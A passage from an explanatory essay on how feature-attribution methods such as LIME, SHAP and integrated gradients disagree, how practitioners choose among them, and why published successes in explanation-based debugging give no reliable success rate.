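agreement = |top k of A ∩ top k of B| / k

Suppose one method ranks a defendant's previous crimes first, age second and time in jail third, while another ranks age first, previous crimes second and race third. They share two of three features, so the agreement is 2/3. A stricter measure, *rank agreement*, counts only features in the same position and is 0 here.

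One study compared six explanation methods on tables, text and photographs. For a neural network that predicted defendants' risk ratings from seven features, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the features in partly opposite orders for multiple defendants. On news articles, rank agreement was mostly below 0.1. On photographs, agreement depended on the size of the parts that the methods scored. LIME and a version of SHAP scored whole regions and had a rank correlation of 0.90, while integrated gradients and SmoothGrad scored single pixels and had one of 0.001.

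Explanation methods can disagree even when they are computed correctly. For the model f = 3a + b at a = 1 and b = 10, the gradient gives a score of 3 to a and 1 to b. Multiplying each gradient by its input gives 3 and 10, as do integrated gradients from a baseline of zero. The gradient shows which feature has more effect per unit of change, while the other two methods show which contributed more to this output. On the tabular data, the gradient agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, and gradient-times-input with integrated gradients, but methods from different pairs disagreed. Agreement between two closely related methods therefore only weakly confirms a diagnosis.

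Krishna and colleagues asked 25 participants, about half from universities and half from industry, to choose between conflicting explanations. Participants chose SHAP in 66.7% of the cases where it was an option, and gradient-times-input in 7.0%. In 33% of cases, they preferred a method for general reasons, such as its theory or how recently it was published. In 32%, they chose the explanation that better matched their intuition, and in 23% they considered LIME and SHAP the right tools for tabular data.

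Choosing the more intuitive explanation is a particular problem when looking for a shortcut. The rule that asthma lowers risk was useful because it contradicted what doctors expected, but a practitioner who also had a more intuitive explanation might have discarded it and missed the fault.

Fourteen participants said they encountered such disagreements in their own work. Seven chose a method by a personal rule, such as ease of use or good documentation, and five had no way to decide. Only two proposed measuring something, such as how faithfully each explanation matched the model. The paper's often-repeated figure, that 86% use arbitrary rules or have no way to decide, refers to 12 of these 14 people.

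*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods agree more. Practitioners would then not have to choose between conflicting explanations. But methods can agree and still mislead, as all five did in the watermark experiment by Clark and colleagues, so editing the disputed feature is still the better test of whether the model relies on it.

Preparing the data differently can also change an explanation. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) describes earlier experiments in which grouping ages into bins changed SHAP's importance scores, even though the trained model stayed the same.

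### How often anyone looks

Published research gives a rough idea of how often developers try to explain their models. Brak, Kaymakcioglu and colleagues (2026), in *A systematic review of machine learning approaches for MRI-based brain tumor analysis*, examined 213 studies published between January 2018 and March 2026. Only 40 of them (18.8%) used any explanation method. Forty studies, including some of the same ones, tested the model on an independent dataset, usually another public collection rather than patients from a new hospital. None reported, in a form the reviewers could extract, how much performance fell with noisier scans or different scanners.

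The 18.8% figure covers studies that used an explanation for any purpose, including to illustrate a model the researchers believed was sound. The share that used one to look for faults in the data must be smaller, unless many teams did so without reporting it. The figure comes from published studies of brain-tumour imaging, so it may not hold for other fields or for products in use.

Practitioners may not know about the tools or may not see a need for them. In *Faulty or Ready?* (Balayn, Rikalo and colleagues, 2023), 18 practitioners with at least three years in industry or public organisations described how they would decide whether a vision model was ready for release. They overlooked some kinds of fault and generally did not use debugging tools from research, even ones that might have helped.

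### Why published successes give no success rate

No known field study or incident report from 2025 or 2026 shows how often practitioners who use explanations find the true cause of a fault. The *Position* survey asked people how far their explanations had achieved their goals, but people can be satisfied with a wrong diagnosis. *Monitoring and Observability of Machine Learning Systems* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2025) used seven focus groups to study how practitioners detect and diagnose faults in working systems. It catalogues the information practitioners collect and how they use it, but does not measure how often their diagnoses are right.

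Experiments can measure a success rate because the researchers know the answer or can check it. In *Explainability for Embedding AI* (2025), for example, developers used LIME and SHAP to look for faults planted in housing data, such as replaced income values in a quarter of the records for expensive areas. Such rates depend on which faults the researchers chose and on participants knowing to look for one. In the study of weak groups in photographs, the participants were students, and the 51% of their hypotheses counted as correct identified where a model failed, not necessarily why.

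Counting published cases would not help, because a team that finds a copyright tag has a paper to write, while a team that stares at heat maps for a week and finds nothing usually does not. Let s be the true success rate, a the share of successes that people publish and b the share of failures. The success rate in the literature is then

sa / (sa + (1 − s)b)

Suppose people publish half of the successes and 2% of the failures. If explanations work 20% of the time, 86% of the published cases will be successes. If they work 60% of the time, the figure will be 97%. The literature would look much the same either way, and nobody knows the real publication rates.

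Researchers also seldom test explanation methods on people. In *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Smith and colleagues (2025) identified 18,254 papers on explainability and interpretability and found that 128 of them, or 0.7%, included a human study. They searched for particular terms, so they may have missed some.

Even a complete record of investigations would contain errors, because practitioners rarely learn the true cause of a fault. If a team blames a shortcut, collects new pictures and sees accuracy rise, it will probably record a success, even if the pictures helped for another reason, as may have happened with the skin-lesion and face classifiers. Leest and colleagues also point out that machine-learning systems fail silently, by making wrong decisions rather than crashing, so some faults may never be investigated or recorded.

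A company could measure its own success rate by planting known faults in copies of its models and giving engineers those copies, along with sound models, for routine review. The engineers would write down a diagnosis before changing anything. Their diagnoses of the sound models would show how often explanations lead to false alarms, which neither Kaur and colleagues nor the bird study measured.
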